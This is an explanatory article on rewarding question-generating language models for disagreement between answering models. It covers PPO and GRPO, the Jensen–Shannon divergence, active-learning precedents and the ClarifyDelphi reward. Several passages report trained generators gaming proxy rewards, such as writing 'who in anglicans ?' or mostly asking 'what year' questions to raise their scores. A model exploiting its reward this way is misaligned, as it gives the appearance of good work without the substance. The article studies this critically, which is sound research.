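# Rewarding question generators for disagreement between models

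## What it means to reward a question for disagreement

A disagreement reward is a training signal for a language model that writes questions. The reward is high when several models answer a question differently, or when one model's judgement changes depending on the answer. Over many rounds of training, the model writes more of the kinds of question that score highly. Designers have used the idea to look for the missing fact that would change a verdict, and to write test questions that distinguish one model from another.

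People reward questions for disagreement in the hope that it marks an *informative question*, meaning one whose answer changes what we should believe about something named in advance, such as the case being judged or which of two models is better. Whether it does depends a good deal on what differs between the models, since people use the word "disagreement" for several different measurements.

### The parts of the training loop

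The *question generator* is the model that writes the questions and receives the reward. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring its behaviour, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to every action available in a given state. The generator is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and whose action is the next token. *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Hauff, 2021) describes question generation in these terms, with the generator as the agent and the programs that score its questions as the environment.

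The *answering models* are the models whose responses to a question the program compares. Each has an *output distribution*, the probability it gives each possible answer, such as 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no. If a model doesn't expose these probabilities directly, the program has to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. The program then reduces the comparison to a *scalar reward*, a single number for the whole question. A common choice for this number is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded measure of how far two or more distributions lie from their average.

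Each question receives a single score, which does not show which words raised or lowered it, and the usual gradient calculation for training neural networks cannot pass through the sampling of words. Policy-gradient methods can still train the generator by scoring a batch of its questions, then raising the probability of the tokens in high-scoring questions and lowering it for the rest. The update follows the average of ∇ log π(a | s) · A, where π(a | s) is the policy's probability for action a in state s, and A is the *advantage*, the result minus the expected result. If every question in a batch scored between 0.5 and 0.9, updating on raw scores would raise the probability of all of them, while updating on advantages would lower the probability of a question that scored 0.5.

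Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO) to keep any one update from changing the policy too much. PPO tracks the ratio r between a token's new probability and its probability before the update. It then maximizes the smaller of two products, r times the token's advantage A and the same product with r clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than a fifth doesn't increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, this setting averaged 0.82, while the same objective without any limit averaged −0.39. PPO usually computes advantages using a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come. Schulman and his colleagues also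 tried penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the new policy and the policy just before each update. People who train language models with PPO commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for drift from the *starting* model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value function, a second network that is typically as large as the policy itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each output's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four candidate questions earn disagreement scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3, and the advantages are about −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and +1.72,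 so the update strongly favours the last question. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and the penalty for drift, which the standard version places in the training objective and not in the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The penalty typically measures drift from the base model or from a version that has already had supervised fine-tuning, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves the penalty out for simplicity and to save memory.

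*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and only the drift penalty still moves the model. So if the answering models agree about every candidate question for a prompt, the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The drift penalty discourages gibberish, because the starting model gives gibberish a very low probability, but it does little to discourage fluent questions that are not worth asking.

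### Scoring questions without an answer key

Designers like to reward disagreement because a program can compute it from the answers alone, even when nobody knows which answer is right. This is convenient for new questions that don't have a written solution yet, and for moral questions, where the right answer may be in dispute.

Earlier rewards for question generation mostly relied on material that people had prepared. The oldest kind measures similarity to a reference question. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, all borrowed from machine translation and summarization, count the words and phrases that a generated question shares with a human-written one. These counts can be very misleading. In an example from Zhu and Hauff, the generated question "The treaty of versailles was subject to the treaty of versailles?" scored 78 out of 100 on METEOR. A sensible question about a passage on pharmacists scored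 zero on BLEU because its wording differed from the reference.

Another kind of reward measures answerability. A question-answering model reads the passage and the generated question, and the reward is high if it finds the expected answer. In a variant that needs no expected answer, the reward is high if the model is confident about any answer. Disagreement rewards were therefore not the first to work without an expected answer, but they favor almost the opposite kind of question. If every answering model puts all its probability on the same answer, the question gets the highest possible confidence reward and no disagreement reward.

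All these rewards assume that a higher score means a better question. Hosking and Riedel (2019) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*. They took a model that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and trained it further with a policy-gradient method. The rewards were fluency according to a separate language model, the score of a question-answering system, and a discriminator's estimate of whether a human wrote the question. Scores generally rose on the measures used as rewards. Three workers then rated 300 questions from 1 to 5.

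| Model | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question-answering and fluency rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| The same plus an adversarial discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The reason is fairly clear from the outputs. For a passage on the founders of the Methodist church, the generator trained only on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which points to the location of the answer without asking anything. The one trained only on fluency kept repeating a stock phrase. Across all rated questions, the question-answering score correlated with human ratings of relevance at 0.439, and the fluency score correlated with human ratings of fluency at 0.355. The scores identified the very worst questions but were poor at telling decent questions from good ones, so Hosking and Riedel suggested using them to filter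 or rerank questions after generation.

Later studies qualify this picture. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, trained a generator on the confidence version of answerability. The share of its questions that people judged answerable fell from 0.67 to 0.46, and the share asking "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%. They attribute this to the question-answering model, which had seen many questions about dates and was confident about them whatever the passage said. A reward for relevance to the passage improved human ratings in their experiment, but all three relevance rewards that Zhu and Hauff tried on a different dataset lowered them. Zhu and Hauff also compared the two versions of answerability directly. The version that used the known answer raised human-judged answerability from 0.67 to 0.72, and the confidence version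 left it at 0.66. This is thin evidence, from 100 passages and three student raters, but it suggests that the reward works less well without the known answer.

*Ask to Learn* (Scialom and Staiano, 2019) already used a reward that compared two responses to a single question. The aim was to generate questions that a reader could not answer from one sentence but could answer from the surrounding paragraph. The reward was a question-answering model's confidence given the paragraph minus its confidence given the sentence alone. In a small human evaluation on a scale of 1 to 5, it raised relevance slightly (2.54 to 2.65) but lowered the ratings for whether the questions made sense (3.21 to 3.09). None of these studies tested a reward for disagreement between answers, but disagreement is also a proxy, so their results are a reason to be cautious about rewarding it.

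### Three measurements that share a name

Suppose a model has to judge a short case in which Dana took a ladder from her neighbour's garden without asking. A question generator proposes, "Had the neighbour told Dana she could borrow his things?"

If one model is asked that question ten times, with the usual randomness in its sampling, it may answer yes six times and no four times. This split is *within-model uncertainty*, and it supports the claim that the model has no settled answer. The cause is easy to see here because the case does not mention permission. With other questions, the cause may be vague wording or a gap in the model's knowledge, and the six-to-four split would look the same either way.

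Suppose the question is left unanswered and a judging model is given two hypothetical answers. It calls the act acceptable if the neighbour had offered his things freely, and wrong if he had refused. The question therefore has *defeasibility*, meaning that one plausible answer would support a judgement and another would overturn it. ClarifyDelphi, a system that writes clarifying questions about moral situations, bases its reward on this difference between judgements. The difference is evidence that the missing fact matters to this judge's verdict, but it doesn't show which answer is true or whether the verdict should depend on that fact.

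Several models may also answer the question differently. If one almost always answers yes across samples and another almost always answers no, a program can tell them apart from their replies alone. This is *between-model disagreement*, the part of the spread in answers that comes from models having different output distributions. Designers of multi-solver rewards usually hope to capture it. It supports the claim that the question separates these models, but doesn't show which is better. In Dana's case both models are guessing, so the split probably reflects their default assumptions about neighbours.

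A question can easily score high on one of these measurements and low on another. "What colour was the ladder?" would scatter one model's samples and might well divide two models, though no colour bears on whether Dana did wrong. Almost any model would answer yes to "Did the ladder belong to the neighbour?", yet a no could overturn the verdict. Within-model uncertainty can also look like between-model disagreement. Two models that each give yes and no a probability of 0.5 will contradict each other half the time if each answers once, even though their output distributions are identical.

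### From choosing questions to inventing them

The idea that disagreement can mark a useful question predates language models. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studies a learner that asks a teacher to label examples as positive or negative, with the goal of asking as few times as possible. Many rules fit the labels received so far. The method draws a committee of these rules at random, then looks for an example that half the committee labels positive and half labels negative. With a large committee, the teacher's label for such an example rules out half of the remaining rules. It therefore provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

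A guessing game shows the gain from choosing questions well. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and the learner names numbers and is told whether each is higher or lower than the secret. Ten random guesses narrow the secret to an interval of length about 1/6 on average, while ten guesses that each halve the remaining interval narrow it to 1/1024. For perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, Seung and colleagues likewise found that the error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but much more slowly with random examples.

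Those results depend on conditions that language models may not meet. The committee members were drawn at random from all the rules still consistent with the evidence, so a split among them was a fair estimate of what remained unknown. A handful of commercial language models is not a random sample of this kind. They may share a mistake, or differ because of how their developers trained them to phrase things. The teacher in the 1992 paper also always replied and never made an error. A disagreement reward may not involve a teacher, in which case the generator is rewarded for the split without anyone learning the correct answer.

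The other large change is the source of the questions. In their perceptron experiments, Seung and his co-authors drew random examples and discarded them until one divided the committee. They noted that this gets slow as the learner improves, because divisive examples become rare, and that constructing queries might be faster. But *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes an attempt by Eric Baum and Kevin Lang to train a network on handwritten characters using queries that the algorithm invented. Many of the resulting images were unrecognizable blends of characters that a human could not sensibly label. Filtering real examples avoids this problem.

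Freund and colleagues also showed that a query the learner constructs can gain the most information possible and still be a poor choice. In their example, there are two secret numbers instead of one, and future test questions are equally likely to concern either. A learner that keeps bisecting the range of the first number gains a full bit from every reply, but after a hundred questions it still has no information about the second. Its error on future questions therefore never falls below a fixed level. The committee method avoids this problem because it keeps receiving random examples about both numbers, and those about the first soon stop causing disagreement.

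Like Baum and Lang's algorithm, a question generator trained with policy gradients constructs its own questions, and the reward does not depend on whether people would want them answered. The drift penalty partly replaces filtering by keeping the wording close to text the starting model would plausibly have written. The subject depends on the prompts and on whatever the designer adds to the reward.

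## Measuring how far answers diverge

A reward for between-model disagreement needs a measure of how far apart the models' output distributions are. For example, one model might assign probability 0.6 to "yes" and another 0.4 when asked whether the neighbour had given Dana permission. The measure should reflect that gap, but it should not rise merely because each model's output is uncertain. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which builds on entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has this property.

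### Entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is. If a model gives answer a the probability p(a), its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and an answer with probability zero adds nothing. The natural logarithm gives a result in *nats*, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. The maximum for k possible answers is ln k, which occurs when the model gives them equal probability, so the maximum for a yes-or-no question is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that answers yes with probability 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673, which is close to that maximum.

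Entropy alone cannot measure disagreement between models. A model that says yes with probability 0.9 and a model that says yes with probability 0.1 both have an entropy of 0.325, though they usually give opposite answers. In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to using entropy to select important tokens when training a language model to reason. They instead measure how far each token's distribution lies from the average for the whole sequence.

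The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It makes an awkward reward, partly because it is asymmetric. If p is 0.9 yes and 0.1 no, and q is an even split, then D(p‖q) is 0.368 and D(q‖p) is 0.511. This is harmless in the penalty for drift, where the starting model is the obvious reference. With two answering models there is no obvious reference, so the score would depend on an arbitrary choice.

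The KL divergence also has no upper limit. Suppose one model is equally likely to say yes or no, and another says no with a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence of the first from the second is 2.76. If the second model's probability of saying no falls to one in a million, the divergence rises to 6.21, although nobody reading the two models' replies would notice any change. If that probability is zero, the divergence is infinite. In GRPO, one infinite score in a group of questions would leave the advantages undefined, and one very large score would dominate the update.

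Finally, the KL divergence compares only two distributions at a time. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023), a robot learning paper, cites this limit and KL's asymmetry as its reasons for using a divergence that can compare a whole group of models at once.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average instead of comparing them directly. For two distributions with average m = (p + q)/2,

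JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

Swapping p and q does not change the JSD. The average m gives every answer at least half the probability that p gives it, so the ratio p(a)/m(a) is at most 2, and the same holds for q. Each KL term is therefore at most ln 2, and so is the JSD. It reaches ln 2 only when the two models have no answer in common. In the example above, where the KL divergence rises from 2.76 to 6.21, the JSD rises from 0.212 to 0.216.

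For n models with output distributions p₁ to pₙ and average m, the general version is

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖m)

The models' average distribution gives each answer at least 1/n of the probability that any one model gives it, so the JSD cannot exceed ln n. It reaches ln n only when every model is certain of a different answer, which requires at least n possible answers. Three models answering a yes-or-no question can score at most 0.637, which is 58% of ln 3. Dividing the JSD by ln n gives a score between 0 and 1, but the maximum is still lower for questions with fewer than n possible answers.

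A disagreement reward need not weight all models equally. For example, a designer could use weights to stop two near-identical versions of one model from counting double. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses a weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions, with weights that depend on how much text each distribution is based on.

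### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

The JSD has a second form that explains why it suits this purpose. Writing out the KL terms and splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln pᵢ(a) − (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) ln m(a)

The first part is the average entropy of the models with its sign reversed. In the second part, ln m(a) is the same for every model, so the sum over models can be done first. The average of the pᵢ(a) is m(a) by definition, which turns the second part into −Σₐ m(a) ln m(a), the entropy of the average. So

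JSD = H(m) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

H(m) is the entropy of the models' pooled answers, which measures their total spread. The average of the H(pᵢ) is the within-model uncertainty. Subtracting this average from H(m) gives the between-model disagreement.

The subtraction matters because models can be uncertain without disagreeing. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) describes a classifier that predicts the flips of a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads. After enough training, it always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time, and more examples won't help. Several such classifiers would each have a high entropy of 0.688 on the next flip, but their pooled entropy would also be 0.688, so their JSD would be zero.

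The JSD is also the *mutual information* between a reply and the identity of the model that gave it, when that model is picked at random from the n models. Mutual information is the average amount that learning one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other. Before you know which model replied, the uncertainty about the reply is H(m). Once you know it was model i, the uncertainty is H(pᵢ). The JSD is H(m) minus the average of H(pᵢ) over the n models.

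Mutual information is symmetric, so the JSD also measures how much the reply reveals about which model gave it. The JSD therefore cannot exceed ln n, the initial uncertainty about which of n equally likely models replied.

### Two questions with the same votes

A simpler score is *vote entropy*. Each model's plurality answer, the one it gives most often, counts as one vote, and the score is the Shannon entropy of the vote shares. Two questions with possible answers A and B, each put to three models, illustrate what vote entropy misses.

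On one question, the models give A with probabilities 1, 1 and 0. The votes are A, A and B, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The vote entropy is

(2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637

The answers split 2/3 and 1/3, so their entropy is 0.637. The pooled distribution has the same split and therefore the same entropy. Because every model is certain, the average entropy of the models' individual distributions is zero, and the JSD is also 0.637. Dividing either the entropy or the JSD by ln 3 (1.099) gives 0.58.

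On the other question, the probabilities of A are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The votes are still A, A and B, and the vote entropy divided by ln 3 is still 0.58. But the pooled probability of A is now 1.6/3, or 0.533, and the entropy of the pooled answers is

0.533 × 0.629 + 0.467 × 0.762 = 0.691

Each model's own entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673

The JSD is 0.691 − 0.673, or 0.018. Dividing by ln 3 gives 0.016, about a thirty-sixth of the score for the other question.

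In the guessing game, on the question where the models are certain, a reply of B must have come from the third model, and a reply of A rules that model out. On the question where the models are unsure, the chance that the third model wrote the reply rises from 33% to 43% if the reply is B and falls to 25% if it is A.

Vote entropy can also miss a real difference. If three models give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.55, all three vote for A, so the vote entropy is zero, but the JSD is more than six times as high as for the unsure models above.

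| Probability of A for each model | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | JSD | JSD ÷ ln 3 | Vote entropy ÷ ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.637 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.58 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.55 | 0.476 | 0.362 | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0 |

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, rejected the entropy of top answers for the same reason. They were testing whether a model's answers on topics such as euthanasia stay the same across paraphrases, related questions and translations. They note that this entropy treats opposite answers the same whether they are uncertain or certain. They chose the JSD because it is symmetric and bounded.

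Their results also show that published values need checking before anyone compares them. They average the JSD between each distribution and a central one, and give the largest possible value for two answers as about 0.46. By their formula it should be 0.216 nats. Both 0.46 and their maximum for three answers, 0.56, are the square roots of the values the formula gives. They probably used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence and is what the `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a common Python library, returns. Taking the square root doesn't change which of two questions scores higher, but it changes the size of the reward. It would reduce the ratio between the two worked cases from 36 to 6.

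### Disagreement as expected information

Statisticians chose experiments by their *expected information gain* long before anyone applied this measure to language models. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The experimenter starts with a prior, the probabilities they give to the possible states of the world before the experiment. The expected information gain is the average drop in entropy from the prior to the updated probabilities. If the experiment is a question and the unknown is which of n equally likely models produces the answers, the expected information gain is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD).

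Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, dealt with a similar problem. A scientist has several rival mechanisms for a phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model, and wants experiments that tell them apart. Box and Hill used Shannon information to develop their criterion, according to *Design of follow up experiments for improving model discrimination and parameter estimation*. A later NASA report by Sidik, *Kullback-Leibler Information Function and the Sequential Selection of Experiments*, describes a sequential procedure for linear models. After each experiment, the experimenter updates the probability of each model and chooses the experiment with the highest expected information to run next. When the procedure stops, the experimenter selects the most probable model.

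Sidik's procedure assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is true and that each result comes from a real experiment. A disagreement reward guarantees neither condition. Without them, the JSD still measures how much a reply reveals about which model gave it. It measures how much we would learn from a true answer only if we treat the models' output distributions as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct.

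### Learners that seek disagreement

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the formula derived above to choose training examples, in a method called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The learner keeps a probability distribution over its possible parameter settings and chooses the example whose label is expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution the most. Computing this directly means updating the distribution for every candidate example and every label it might receive, which takes 2,000 updates for 1,000 candidates with two possible labels. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, the expected reduction equals the entropy of the predicted label minus its average entropy under each parameter setting, which can be computed without an update for each candidate. The parameter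 settings take the place of the answering models.

Their experiments show that the subtraction helps when the data are noisy. They compared BALD with a method that uses only the entropy of the predicted label, and with Query by Committee, which counts votes. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between two classes, both other methods did poorly because neither separates noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. On many of the real datasets, the entropy method did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise, and Query by Committee was often only slightly worse. Sampled answers from language models can be very noisy, so a question generator's situation is closer to that of the artificial dataset.

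Houlsby and colleagues also extend BALD to cases where only part of what the learner doesn't know is of interest, by averaging over the rest *before* computing the within-model term. Suppose we want questions that distinguish two large models from two small ones. On some question, one model of each size is certain of A and the other is certain of B. The JSD across the four models is 0.693, the highest possible for two answers. But after averaging within each size, both groups are evenly split, and the score is zero, because the answer helps identify the model but not its size. A designer who knows in advance what a question should reveal can build that into the reward.

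In reinforcement learning, researchers have used disagreement to reward an agent for exploring. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) trained a group of models to predict the outcome of each possible action, each model on a different part of the agent's experience. They valued an action by the JSD among the models' predictions. They derived this measure from information gain, which is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before seeing an outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes. Using Bayes' rule, they rewrote this as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. They credit McCallum and Nigam (1998) with earlier using the JSD among a committee of classifiers to choose which documents people should label.

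Shyam and colleagues tested the method on a chain of 50 states in which an agent moves left or right, with the effects of the two actions swapped in about half the states, chosen at random. Their agent tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two earlier methods covered 40% after 60. When they made one end of the chain random, their agent slowed down but still explored it. Random outcomes make all the models' predictions equally uncertain, so they don't raise the JSD. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) adopts the derivation to send a robot where its model lacks information rather than where the data are noisy.

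The idea also works without the JSD. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) used five neural networks that each predict a single outcome, and rewarded the agent for the variance among the five predictions. If an outcome is random, each network eventually learns to predict its mean, so the predictions converge and the reward fades. A reward for prediction error would stay high as long as the outcome stayed random. Like a disagreement reward for questions, the variance depends only on the predictions, so the agent can compute it before it sees the outcome.

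These results only partly carry over to question generators. In both exploration systems, the agent acts, sees the outcome and trains its models on it, so the models disagree less about a given action as they learn. But if the answering models stay fixed, the same question earns the same reward however many times the generator writes it. A related problem appeared even in Shyam and colleagues' system, which scored each action as if the models would not change along the way. Their agent sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states, when it would have learned more by visiting many different ones.

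The number of models matters too. Shyam and colleagues argue that a fairly small group can approximate the full range of plausible models. But *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), which used groups of 32 as standard, reports that its own method significantly outperformed theirs as the group got smaller. Although this comparison comes from the developers of the rival method and concerns networks that predict physical states, it adds to the doubt about treating a handful of language models as a representative sample.

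### Getting the probabilities

The formulas assume that each model's output distribution is known. For multiple-choice questions, the easiest way to obtain it is to read the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters as its next token, which takes only one call. Moore and colleagues did this. They checked that the models put most of their probability on "A" or "B", and left out several small models that failed this test. They also randomized the order of the options, since most of the smaller models they tried were sensitive to it.

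Even where a company exposes these probabilities, they may be of little use. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token doesn't indicate their final answer. When the program has to count repeated replies instead, the result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so a model that favours A by 0.6 to 0.4 answers A every time. Each model then looks certain, and the JSD equals the vote entropy. The worked case with a JSD of 0.018 would score 0.637.

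With free-text answers, the program also has to decide which replies count as the same answer. If it treats every distinct string as a separate answer, identical models can get the highest possible score. Suppose three identical models each write ten replies, and all thirty are worded differently. The pooled entropy is ln 30 and each model's entropy is ln 10, so the difference is ln 3, the maximum for three models.

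Moore and colleagues had Llama 3 label the stance of each free-text reply as for or against the topic, with a neutral label in some tests. Its labels agreed substantially with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a median Fleiss' kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They caution that all three judges are language models and may make the same mistakes. Most models were less consistent in free text than in multiple choice, but Llama 2 was more consistent.

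Merging answer classes can lower the true JSD but never raise it, so a coarse grouping may hide a real difference, such as when two models both say no but for incompatible reasons. A fine grouping, however, leaves few replies in each class. Chen and Khisti analyse a similar trade-off in detecting machine-written text, where they sort words by predictability. They find that the best number of classes grows roughly with the fifth root of the amount of data, so doubling the classes requires about 32 times as much text. That rate is specific to their problem, but it suggests using few answer classes when there are only ten replies from each model.

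### Small samples overstate disagreement

Counting replies also biases the JSD estimate upward. Houlsby and colleagues note that entropies are notoriously hard to estimate from samples without bias.

If a question has two answers and a model gives answer A with probability p, the share of A in N replies varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. The entropy curve bends downward, with second derivative −1/[p(1 − p)] at p, so this variation lowers the average entropy estimate by about half the variance times the size of the second derivative. The p(1 − p) factors cancel, leaving a shortfall of about 1/(2N).

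With 10 replies from each of three models, the estimate of each model's entropy is too low by about 1/20, or 0.050 nats. The pooled entropy uses all 30 replies and is too low by only about 1/60, or 0.017 nats. The JSD is the pooled entropy minus the models' average entropy, so its estimate is too high by the difference, 0.033 nats. Three identical models, whose true JSD is zero, would score about 0.033 on average. The models with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 have a true JSD of 0.018, so the bias is nearly twice the true value and they would score about 0.051 on average. Reducing the bias to a tenth of that true value would take about 190 replies from each model.

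With n models, k possible answers and N replies from each model, the bias is approximately

(k − 1)(n − 1) / (2nN)

Individual scores scatter widely around these averages. For three identical models with 10 replies each, the chance of a score above t is roughly e^(−30t), so about one question in twenty would score above 0.10 by chance. A generator that learns from the highest-scoring questions in each group will learn partly from questions that scored high by chance.

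Sampling only one reply from each model is much worse. A single reply gives no information about within-model uncertainty, so the estimate of that term is always zero. Three identical models that each choose between two answers with equal probability will all give the same reply only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they score 0.637 nats, so their average score is 0.48 nats. Vote entropy is also unreliable in small samples. A model that gives A with probability 0.6 has about a one-in-six chance of giving more Bs than As in ten replies, and a one-in-five chance of a tie.

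Under GRPO, subtracting the same expected bias from every score in a group changes nothing, because the group mean falls by that amount too. The harm comes from bias that differs between questions. If three identical models always give the same answer, the estimate is correctly zero. If each model splits evenly between two answers, the estimate is too high by 0.033 or slightly more, and with five answers in regular use the bias is about 0.13. With small samples, the score therefore rewards vague and open-ended questions, even though the JSD is supposed to subtract that kind of uncertainty.

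Shuffling the replies corrects each question's score separately. The program pools the replies, reassigns them to the models at random, and recomputes the JSD, repeating this many times. The average is the score to expect if the models were identical and the replies had the same overall spread, and the program subtracts it from the original score. This needs no further calls to the models. It slightly underrates questions on which each model consistently gives a different answer from the others, by roughly 0.03 out of 0.64 in the worked case. It also doesn't remove random variation from sampling, which only more replies can reduce.

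## Questions whose possible answers would change a judgement

The JSD can also compare two verdicts from one model, such as the judge's verdicts on Dana under the two possible answers about permission. It then measures the question's defeasibility rather than disagreement between models.

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used this divergence as the reward for a question generator. This is early work on small models. The generator, the model that invents answers and the judge have about 770 million parameters each. The judge is Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of what people find acceptable in everyday situations. It reads a short description of an action and rates it bad, ok or good.

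Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually kind, but offering one to a toddler is irresponsible. If a description leaves out the recipient, "Who did you offer it to?" is worth asking because the answer could change the judgement. The answer to "When did you offer it?" would rarely change it.

### From a question to a reward

The reward for a single question takes six steps to compute.

1. The question generator reads a situation, such as "offering someone a cup of coffee", and writes a question.
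2. An answer model writes two answers. One is a *strengthener*, which supports the usual judgement of the situation, and the other is a *weakener*, which undermines it. For "Who did you offer it to?" they might be "a colleague" and "a toddler".
3. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares each answer with the situation. The program drops answers that the situation already implies, because they add nothing, and answers that contradict it.
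4. Another model fuses each answer with the situation into one sentence, such as "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
5. Delphi reads the two fused sentences, and the program takes its probabilities for bad, ok and good in each case.
6. The program computes the JSD of these two distributions, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation.

The result is the reward for PPO, which also penalizes drift from the starting generator. The researchers computed the fixed mean and standard deviation before training by scoring one question from the starting generator for each training situation. No person answers questions during training. Once trained, the generator needs only the situation to produce a question, and a real user can answer it.

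Here is an example with made-up probabilities.

| Question | Invented answer | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Who did you offer it to? | A toddler | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| When did you offer it? | Late in the evening | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

For the "who" question, the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.053 nats, and the average of their separate entropies is 0.679. The JSD is the difference, 0.374, and its maximum is 0.693. For the "when" question, the JSD is 0.864 − 0.847, or 0.017. If the starting generator's questions had a mean JSD of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the rewards would be +1.56 for the "who" question and −0.82 for the "when" question.

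The program reads Delphi's probabilities directly, so it avoids the bias of counting a few replies. But the score depends on a single pair of invented answers. If the answer model had written "a friend" and "a neighbour", the "who" question would have scored close to zero.

The calculation also gives both answers equal weight, however unlikely one is. Few people offer coffee to toddlers, and if that answer had a 1% chance and the JSD used weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the score for the "who" question would fall from 0.374 to 0.020, about the same as for the "when" question. Equal weights suit a search for rare but serious exceptions, but they overstate how much the answer will change the verdict on average.

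The reward also doesn't depend on Delphi's verdict on the original situation. If both invented answers changed that verdict in the same way, the JSD would be near zero, even though either answer would matter. Requesting one weakener and one strengthener makes this less likely.

### What the generator learned from

Pyatkin and colleagues first trained the generator on questions that people had written. For each of 6,425 situations, five crowdworkers imagined a colleague asking for advice and wrote a clarifying question. Their instructions were, above all, to think of questions whose answers might change their judgement. So the generator was trained on many such questions before it received any reward.

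The workers rarely agreed on what to ask. For "tipping people decently", three asked about the quality of the service, one asked what the people had done, and one asked whether the tipper could afford it. More than one worker wrote exactly the same question in only 10% of situations. A reward for similarity to a reference question would have penalized many good questions.

The answer model needed examples of questions whose answers could weaken or strengthen a judgement. An existing dataset contained statements that weaken or strengthen everyday judgements, but no questions, so the researchers had GPT-3 write a question that each statement could answer. This produced about 80,000 examples. For the judgement "Your kids should be your number one priority", GPT-3 wrote "What are your kids' ages?" for both a weakening statement (they are adults) and a strengthening one (they are toddlers). The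 questions it wrote for both kinds of statement most often began with "why".

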